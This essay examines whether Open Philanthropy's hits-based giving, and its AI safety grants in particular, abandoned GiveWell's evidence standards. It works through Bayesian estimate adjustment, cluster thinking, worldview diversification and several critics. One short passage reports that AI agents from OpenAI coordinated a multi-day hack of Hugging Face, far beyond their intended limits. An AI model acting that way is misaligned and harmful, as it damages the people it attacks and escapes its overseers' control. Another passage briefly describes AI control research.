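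Sempere's main complaint was that Open Philanthropy was too slow to leave the programme. In 2019 it wrote that GiveWell's charities were becoming harder to beat, yet it gave out about half of the $200 million after that. Its staff replied in the comments that spending only appeared to jump in 2019 because multi-year grants were recorded all at once, and that the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. They argued that a sudden exit would have made future grantees and staff afraid to rely on Open Philanthropy, and that working with Cockburn had taught them a lot about funding advocacy. The accounting explains the apparent jump, but not why the budget held steady for two more years. The concern about trust partly explains that.

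Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme became an independent organisation, Just Impact, in 2021, with $50 million from Open Philanthropy. *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021) reported a further $39 million from five other donors. Staff gave such fundraising as a reason the final grant could be worthwhile even if the work itself fell below their usual bar. Whether that reason holds depends on what the other donors would otherwise have done with their money. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* described the arrangement as a valuable experiment.

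Ozzie Gooen, who had commented on Sempere's drafts, agreed that an ideal funder would probably have spent less on the cause, but he didn't think worse of Open Philanthropy for it. He explained that such reviews are risky to write because many potential critics hope for money from the funder, or from people who listen to it, and are afraid of upsetting its staff. Open Philanthropy's staff read an early draft of Sempere's review and encouraged him to publish it. Still, this fear is probably a greater obstacle in AI safety, where Open Philanthropy funds so many of the people who know enough to judge the work.

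### When a forecast comes true

By 2026 some AI agents had acted far outside the limits their developers intended. For example, agents from OpenAI coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this make it harder to dismiss the risk as speculation, and they count in favour of people who took it seriously in 2015. But they don't show whether the grants reduced the risk, because a funder can be right about a risk and still fund the wrong work.

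Suppose a donor in 2016 thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real and, if so, a 50% chance that grants could reduce it. The chance that both were true was 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the incidents have raised the first figure to 90%, the combined chance is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, which is a good reason to spend more on the problem. But further incidents can't raise it above 50% without better evidence about what grants can do.

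The funder's leaders mostly describe learning about the danger. Cari Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she had not fully felt the urgency of AI safety until she saw the evidence of AI progress accumulate. Berger describes a similar change of mind in his letter. Both have grounds to trust the colleagues who saw the danger earlier. But someone who is good at predicting what AI will do may still be bad at choosing projects that make it safer. The line between a productive bet and pure speculation "isn't always obvious in advance", as Tuna admits, and for AI grants it may not be obvious afterwards either.

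The incidents don't prove that the grants failed, because there might have been more or worse ones without ten years of safety research. A grantee's contribution is easy to identify in one case, where Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently. Having people who can do that makes the world better prepared, although investigating an attack is much less valuable than preventing it.

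Redwood also works on AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if its goals are bad. Someone could measure whether agents cause less harm in realistic tests under Redwood's methods than under a company's usual safeguards, and whether companies then adopt the methods. Even a clear success would not show how AI systems much more capable than those tested would behave.

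## Did hits-based giving reconcile evidence-based giving with AI work, or abandon it?

Whether hits-based giving reconciled evidence-based giving with AI work or abandoned it depends on which part of GiveWell's approach one means. GiveWell aimed to do the most good per dollar, had rules for weighing evidence, and gave donors public proof they could check. Open Philanthropy kept the goal, loosened the rules, and largely dropped the public proof for its riskier grants.

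### What changed and what didn't

Karnofsky wanted to do as much expected good as possible even in 2011, when he was arguing against taking expected-value estimates literally. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he described both GiveWell and GiveWell Labs as "fundamentally about maximization". In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, because a donor who does no good faces nothing comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

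But his staff no longer had to show, on a common scale, that a grant did more good than the alternatives. They compared grants with cash transfers to poor people when they could. Otherwise they asked rougher questions, such as whether a grant would probably strengthen an important part of its field. An AI grant had to look strong compared with other AI grants and have a reasonable chance of competing with grants in other causes. A funder that works this way may be doing the most good per dollar, but it can't demonstrate that it is.

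The rules for weighing evidence changed more. In 2011 GiveWell generally preferred strong evidence that a donation would do a lot of good to weak evidence that it would do far more. Open Philanthropy was willing to act on weak evidence if the possible benefit was large enough and its staff had studied the subject.

GiveWell let readers follow its bed-net calculation line by line and see it change its mind when a test went badly. Devex's *How effective altruism can scale* reports that GiveWell removed No Lean Season, a programme of loans for seasonal migration, from its list of top charities after a randomised trial found no evidence that the loans affected migration. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, told its readers in 2016 that its public write-ups would not always persuade people who didn't already trust it.

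The change of standards was partly a change of audience. GiveWell advised strangers who had no way to question its staff, whereas Open Philanthropy mostly spent the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who could ask its staff anything. Private donors don't have to prove their case to the public before giving money away. Still, the public has some stake in grants that may influence AI companies and governments. A small donor who wanted to copy Open Philanthropy's AI grants also had much less to check than one who copied GiveWell.

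### Do the 2011 and 2016 arguments fit together?

Hits-based giving can be consistent with Karnofsky's earlier standard of evidence. In 2011 he told donors to nearly ignore huge, unreliable estimates, and in 2016 he wanted to fund projects with a 90% chance of failure. The 2011 adjustment penalises unreliable estimates rather than risky projects. If long experience shows that one in ten drugs of a certain type works, he could fund a trial of the next one without contradicting himself.

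AI grants are different because the projects are risky and the estimates are also unreliable. Whether the grants still look worthwhile after the 2011 adjustment depends on the prior. Karnofsky's examples used a bell curve in ordinary units, where a value of 1,000 is practically impossible if the standard deviation is 1. But he also said that one could apply the same analysis to the logarithms of the values, which gives a very different result.

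Suppose the value of grants varies by orders of magnitude. On a scale of base-10 logarithms, the typical grant is at 0, which means a value of 1, and the spread (standard deviation) is 1, so about two thirds of grants are worth between 0.1 and 10. Someone estimates that an AI grant is worth 1,000, which is 3 on this scale. The estimate also has a spread of 1, so the true value could easily be 100 or 10,000. Since the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, the adjusted value is halfway between them:

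(0 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.5, and 10^1.5 ≈ 32

The adjustment removes about 97% of the estimated value, but the grant still looks 32 times as good as a typical one. *Error adjusted expected value*, a 2011 blog post that welcomed Karnofsky's argument, concluded that highly uncertain estimates should barely change a donor's prior expectations, but with a prior like this one, such estimates can change them substantially.

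The 32 is a median, and a donor who maximises expected value should use the mean. The mean is about 119, because the small chance of an enormous success pulls it up. (For the same reason, the mean of the prior is about 14 although its median is 1.)

Suppose there is also a proven project with an estimated value of 10 and a spread of only 0.1. The table shows the adjusted medians for donors with different priors.

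| Spread of the prior | Proven project, estimate 10 | Speculative project, estimate 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 32 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 250 |

The evidence about the two projects is the same in every row. A donor should choose the proven project if they think 95% of grants are within a factor of 10 of the typical one (a spread of 0.5), and the speculative project if they think 95% are within a factor of 100 (a spread of 1). People can therefore disagree about AI grants just because they disagree about how widely the value of grants varies, which nobody has measured across all causes.

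This is why it mattered that Karnofsky came to see philanthropy as a "hits business". If a few successes account for most of the good that donors do, the value of grants must vary enormously, and the prior should have a wide spread. His study of past philanthropy gave him some evidence for that. On this reading, he kept the 2011 method and updated one of its inputs, as a Bayesian should.

But a wide prior isn't enough, because the result also depends on how wrong the estimate for an AI grant might be, and the historical cases don't show that. If the estimate's spread is 3, so that it could easily be a thousand times too high or too low, the adjusted value of the speculative project falls from 32 to 2, and the proven project again has the higher value. The logarithmic version is also worse at stopping Pascal's mugging. With a spread of 1 for both the prior and the claim, a claim of a million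 is adjusted to 1,000. A donor who uses this version has to assume much larger errors for wilder claims and judge for herself which claims are wild.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

A funder that compares many causes and chooses the most promising also faces the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if none of the estimates is biased.

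If a funder estimates the value of 100 projects that are all worth exactly 1, and the estimates have a spread of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (a factor of ten), the project with the highest estimate will typically look about 300 times as good as it is. According to GiveWell, Will Crouch, whose argument about deworming Karnofsky had criticised, agreed in 2011 that the highest estimates would probably be too high and the lowest too low.

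The Bayesian adjustment corrects for this if the funder has the right prior and knows how large its errors are. If it thinks the spread of its errors is 0.5 when it is really 1, it will adjust the estimate of 1,000 to about 250 instead of 32. Proven charities suffer less from the curse because their estimates have smaller errors. AI risk is an obvious candidate for the curse, since Open Philanthropy chose it from a long list of causes and its claimed stakes were higher than those of almost any other cause on the list. The choice may still have been right, but the funder should expect more disappointment than its first estimate suggests.

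A change in the facts could also explain the change in conclusions. Dario Amodei, who worked out the 2011 mathematics, argued in the comments on the same post that most proposed extreme threats were poorly understood and relatively far off. He doubted he would ever have to choose in practice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that reduced poverty. He was mostly discussing biological weapons, and his main doubt was whether private donors could do anything useful. If they could, he was confident that a calculation would favour acting.

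By 2016 Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy on AI grants. He could have taken that role without changing his evidence standard, by becoming convinced that there was useful work to do. The same is true of Karnofsky, whose biggest reservation about AI work had long been its tractability. So the two posts are logically consistent. Whether the AI grants satisfied both depends on judgments about the prior, the errors and the usefulness of the work, and Karnofsky never published numbers for all of these.

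### Cluster thinking

In 2014, Karnofsky also tried to combine caution with unusual ideas. He described two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, people build one model of the situation, make their best guess at each part and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, they look at the decision from several points of view, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. They then weigh the conclusions, limiting how much any uncertain one can count.

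He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might cut the estimate for the vaccines by half twice, leaving 25% of it. She might be far harder on the space charity, cutting its estimate by 95%, then 75%, then 80%, then 95% again:

0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1/8,000

The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccines'. An estimate that high is easy to reach, because billions of people might one day live in space. A cluster thinker would count the high estimate as one point in the space charity's favour and weigh it against the better evidence and stronger organisation behind the vaccines.

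Karnofsky thought this produced better decisions because it is less vulnerable to a single mistake. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten conditions that must all hold for it to be worth freezing one's body in the hope of later revival. He gave each a probability of 50% to 80%, so the probability that all ten hold is between about 0.1% and 11%. But if the probability of one condition is really 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson forgot a condition, the answer is completely wrong. Karnofsky also gave the example of a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping from a height. She should limit how much any argument influences her, because she would use the same impaired judgment to look for flaws in it.

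He still wanted people to make such arguments, however. He believed the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and makes assumptions easy to discuss. He said, for example, that he had underrated some effective altruists' views about catastrophic risks because he hadn't realised how much work had gone into them.

This led Karnofsky to think that a bet on a probably flawed idea was worth making if it would help people test and improve the idea and didn't get in the way of a better bet. He had founded GiveWell in this spirit, expecting to be wrong about many things. The rule fits the early AI grants well. A small grant to a research group that welcomes criticism can be sensible even if the theory behind it is probably wrong, because somebody may find the mistake. The rule fits the $30 million OpenAI grant less well, because that grant's main purpose was to influence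 an organisation rather than test an idea.

The obvious danger is rationalisation. Helen Toner asked in the comments on GiveWell's post how to tell a person who is weighing many considerations from one who produces a new reason whenever someone refutes the last. Karnofsky replied that it was often hard and that he made mistakes in both directions. Nick Beckstead worried about rationalising in the same way, because if he had ten arguments for a view and lost one, he could always say that he had nine left.

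Karnofsky also published a formal model of cluster thinking, but commenters pointed out problems with it. Beckstead imagined one model that values a bet at 1,000, give or take 10, and another that values it at 10,000, give or take 100. Karnofsky's formula combines them into about 1,089, but if the two models are equally likely to be right, the expected value is 5,500. The formula gives the second model little weight because its error is larger, though even that error is tiny compared with the difference between the two estimates. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the write-up had confused the expected value with the median, which can differ greatly, as they do for the grant worth either 32 or 119. Karnofsky's model therefore doesn't prove that limiting the weight of uncertain arguments is a good habit, though it may still be one.

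### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Open Philanthropy applied this attitude to its budget through worldview diversification, which means splitting money between plausible sets of values and assumptions. In one worldview, proven charities for the global poor are the best use of money, while in others, farm animals or global catastrophic risks come first.

Karnofsky used chickens to illustrate the problem. GiveWell estimated that AMF's bed nets could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen has two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for each cent. The campaigns are then 10,000 times as good per dollar as bed nets to someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's, and worthless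 to someone who thinks chickens don't matter. Very few views about chickens make the two causes roughly equal.

Karnofsky's main reason against betting everything on the worldview that looks best was diminishing returns. He guessed that in a field like AI risk or farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a donor has ten equal shares of money to divide among ten worldviews, and one share does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting all ten shares into the best worldview would do about 10 units of good, while putting one share into each would do 14.

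- All ten shares go to the best worldview: 5 × 2 = 10.
- Each worldview gets one share: 5 + 9 = 14.

Diversifying does more good here. But if the best worldview is 20 times as good as the others, concentrating does 40 units of good and diversifying does 29. The two choices do equal good when the best worldview is nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky himself said that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, and his figures for chickens allow a factor of 10,000.

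He nevertheless regarded the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark". He had seen reasonable people understand the case for each one and reject it, and he was unsure about comparing them by expected value at all. He said this uncertainty was hard to model and probably something like cluster thinking. So worldview diversification doesn't provide independent support for the compromise. A donor who rejects cluster thinking and trusts large expected-value estimates will see little reason to diversify.

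Carl Shulman gave a more direct reason to expect smaller differences in a comment on the 2014 post. He thought people often get enormous ratios by considering the greatest possible benefits of one cause but not of the other. For example, they may count effects on future generations for AI safety but not for bed nets. He didn't think the best options would differ by ten orders of magnitude if people treated both causes alike. This is plausible, but the options could still differ by a factor much larger than nine.

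Karnofsky's other main argument was ethical. He imagined people with different values who must agree how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever becomes rich should support everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. Under his assumptions, the rich person would lose at most half of what she could have achieved by her own values, and the others would gain far more by theirs. This is a fair principle for a billionaire, but it doesn't help her decide which values are plausible enough to deserve a share. Karnofsky acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had no detailed method for this. He also didn't recommend diversifying to individuals who give $100 or even $100,000 a year.

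Worldview diversification allowed Open Philanthropy to fund both AI work and bed nets without claiming that AI work was better or that AI risk was unimportant. This reconciled evidence-based giving with AI work at the level of the whole budget, but GiveWell's standard didn't apply within the AI budget.

Karnofsky hoped that diversification would also help people judge Open Philanthropy. He named AI as a cause in which it would more likely than not have no impact. But if it worked on ten very different causes, it could expect at least one hit even if each was a long shot, and he thought a complete lack of hits would be some evidence that it was doing something wrong. This is a useful test of Open Philanthropy's general judgment but a poor test of its AI grants, because it could pass with a success in chicken welfare even if its AI work failed.

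### Two standards in 2026

Coefficient Giving still funds both evidence-based charities and AI work. In December 2025 it committed $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations, and it later raised this to $1 billion. It calls the increase a "one-off surge". It expects much more philanthropic money to reach evidence-based charities in the coming years, and wants them to grow in time to use it.

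GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. It had also lowered its cost-effectiveness bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which it estimated would allow about $90 million of extra grants that year. The lower bar lets GiveWell fund grants that do less good per dollar, but it doesn't reduce how much GiveWell needs to know about what a grant will do.

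The commitment is the best evidence against the claim that the funder gave up evidence-based giving. The funder's spending on AI safety, security and field-building was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, so it is giving roughly equal amounts under the two standards. But this balance is new and may not last. Under the original plan for the year, AI would have received nearly six times as much as GiveWell's recommendations.

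The arrangement also makes funding under the older standard depend on decisions made under the newer one. Most of the money GiveWell expects to move this year comes from a funder whose leaders use judgment to decide how much each worldview gets. GiveWell can require strong evidence for every grant it makes, but it can't require the same evidence for the funder's decision that sets the size of its budget.

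### Was the trust transferable?

Benjamin Hoffman, who had called the OpenAI board seat expensive, criticised the movement more broadly the same month in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, comparing it to a three-year-old who fills her own behaviour chart with stickers and expects her parents to be proud. He argued that GiveWell had earned trust by promising measurable results, and that Open Philanthropy was using that trust to do things nobody could measure.

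Hoffman argued that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had made increasingly large claims about their own judgment. At first GiveWell claimed only to choose among existing charities better than other donors did. Open Philanthropy then began to help design new projects, which meant claiming that it could judge a plan as well as a founder could. With the OpenAI grant, it bought influence over an organisation without having a specific plan, as though it deserved a say in any large project. Each step required more trust in the funder, but Hoffman thought it had not yet shown that its earlier work had succeeded.

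Hoffman didn't think GiveWell had proved its results either. It measured its impact by website visits and the money it moved to charities, which reflect how much people trusted it rather than how many lives it saved. His main example was VillageReach, a charity that worked on immunisation logistics in Mozambique. GiveWell had estimated that the charity could save a life for $1,000, and its recommendation brought in more than $2 million. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt the pilot programme's results and told Hoffman so by email, but on its public page it said it had stopped recommending the charity mainly because of a lack of room for more funding. It also continued to count the $2 million towards its own impact.

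Hoffman called GiveWell's credibility "a sort of loan", since donors had given it credit for results that nobody had yet checked. He also complained that GiveWell had stopped commissioning external reviews in 2013. He acknowledged that it was unusually good by the standards of large funders and described its own contribution honestly, and in a later comment he praised it for letting readers trace its sources. But he wanted people who favoured concentrated decision-making to argue for it openly. When he asked the movement's leaders about this, they usually said only that people seemed eager to trust them, so they might as well put that trust to good use.

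Karnofsky has a good reply. He announced publicly in 2016 that the new grants did not meet GiveWell's standard, and he separated the two organisations partly so that debatable grants would neither benefit from GiveWell's reputation nor damage it. Tuna and Moskovitz had worked closely with the staff for years, so they were hardly deceived. A funder that moves its money to projects with a higher expected value can justifiably raise its estimate of the good it does, if it has estimated that value honestly.

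GiveWell has also earned some of the trust it was given in advance. It compared households with and without new nets in the Congo, which is the kind of check Hoffman said was missing. The AI grants have no equivalent, so his complaint now applies mainly to them. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that a hit in any of Open Philanthropy's causes would probably help its credibility. That is close to what Hoffman feared, because people may then trust the AI grants because of a success with hens or bed nets.

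### Weak evidence and very large numbers

Other critics objected to the AI argument itself. In 2015, before Open Philanthropy had published its case for hits-based giving, Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article about an effective altruism conference at Google. He was troubled by arguments that multiplied a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction by an astronomical number of future people. In his view, nobody could tell whether a gift to MIRI would reduce the risk by a very small fraction, which would make it excellent, or by a fraction many orders of magnitude smaller, which would make it useless. He also found it suspicious that a movement full of people who worked with computers had concluded that the best way to save the world was to fund computer research.

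The usual reply is that the risk isn't tiny, and MIRI's key staff expected to show that it was at least 1%, or at least 10%. This answers the charge of Pascal's mugging against the cause, but not Matthews's point about the individual gift. We could know that the chance of danger is 1% or 10% and still not know whether $1 million removes one part in 100,000 of it or one part in a billion. His suspicion about computer people is weaker, since people often notice a problem first in the field they know best. But it is a fair warning to a funder that relied so much on who found the argument convincing.

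David Thorstad, a philosopher, has questioned the large numbers more systematically. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he showed that a high risk of extinction can make it less valuable, not more, to survive the present century. Suppose each century is worth v and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century. The value of getting through this century, including the century itself and everything after it, is v/r. If a donor removes a fraction f of this century's risk, the chance of survival rises by f × r, so she gains:

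f × r × (v/r) = f × v

Because the risk r cancels out, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and removing all of it is worth only one century. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, so a high risk doesn't make work to reduce it astronomically important, though people who expect a high risk have usually assumed that it does.

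Supporters of AI safety work can reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.001 = 20 centuries. Many of them expect risk to fall in roughly this way, because a safe and very capable AI system might help prevent other disasters. Thorstad answers that this is a strong claim about the far future and needs strong evidence. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* makes a similar demand of people who expect AI systems to improve themselves at an accelerating rate, pointing out that good ideas tend to become harder to find and that progress often runs into bottlenecks.

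The best defence of Open Philanthropy is that its case didn't require either claim. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects on society, and preventing a catastrophe that killed most people alive today would justify a lot of spending even if nobody cared about later centuries. But without the later centuries the estimated benefit is much smaller, and an AI grant then has to compete with bed nets on more equal terms. Thorstad's argument therefore does the most damage to donors who use the far future to decide in advance that AI grants are better.

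In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (Wired, 2024), the philosopher Leif Wenar argued that charity evaluators advertise the lives a programme saves but say far too little about the harm it may do, and that effective altruism's calculations about the distant future had even less to support them. If he is right, Open Philanthropy had no sound standard to abandon, because GiveWell was already too confident in its figures.

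Wenar's criticism goes too far for bed nets. The trials counted child deaths from all causes, so the 17% reduction they found already accounts for any deaths the nets caused during the trials. The trials can't detect some harms, such as damage to local institutions, but they limit how large any fatal harms could be. No comparable figure exists for AI grants, where good and bad effects might both be large and go unnoticed, so his criticism is stronger there than in the cases he is best known for.

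### Was the change too slow?

Some rationalists think both sides of this dispute defer too much to GiveWell's old standard. They think it was a mistake to ask for measured results or expert support for an unprecedented danger, and that Karnofsky took years to see this and then changed his mind for a poor reason, because respectable people had begun to agree with the argument. Gwern Branwen has made a similar complaint about Karnofsky's slow retreat.

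Yudkowsky made the general case in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He criticised what he called modest epistemology, the habit of distrusting one's own reasoning whenever experts or most other people disagree. He thought a person could often judge whether a field would have noticed a mistake by asking what its members gain from looking for it. AI researchers in 2012 had little to gain from studying the long-term risks of their work. Karnofsky could have learned this by asking a few of them, without waiting for a book by an Oxford philosopher.

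This complaint also has a mathematical side. Robert Wiblin imagined someone who uses cluster thinking to compare a space charity with one that helps people on Earth. She believes that only the solar system exists, and she gives the space charity the maximum score for possible impact. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times as large, but her decision doesn't change because the charity already had the maximum score. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails in the cases that matter most. Beckstead gave a more ordinary example of an action that is weird, rude and against company policy, and that might also cause a nuclear meltdown. He argued that the risk of a meltdown should be able to outweigh everything else.

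Karnofsky replied to Wiblin that it could be perfectly rational not to react to the discovery. He thought it was best to explore ideas with sequence thinking and evaluate them with cluster thinking, so that some people would take up the seemingly enormous issues and strengthen the case for them. That is roughly what happened with AI risk. However, this approach requires someone else to fund the exploration while the cautious donor waits.

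Waiting for experts to endorse an idea can reduce the good a donation does. Suppose a donation does ten times as much good when a field has a tenth of the money. A donor who thinks an argument has a 10% chance of being right could give now, or wait until experts have raised her estimate to 30%, by which time the field has ten times the money. Giving now is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and waiting is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If she starts at 1%, giving now is worth only 0.1, so she should wait. Hits-based giving recommends acting before an idea becomes popular, so by the principles Karnofsky published in 2016, he had probably waited too long for endorsements.

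Karnofsky's best defence is that he also feared in 2012 that MIRI's work might increase the danger. An early gift does ten times as much good if the work helps, but it also does more harm if the work backfires.
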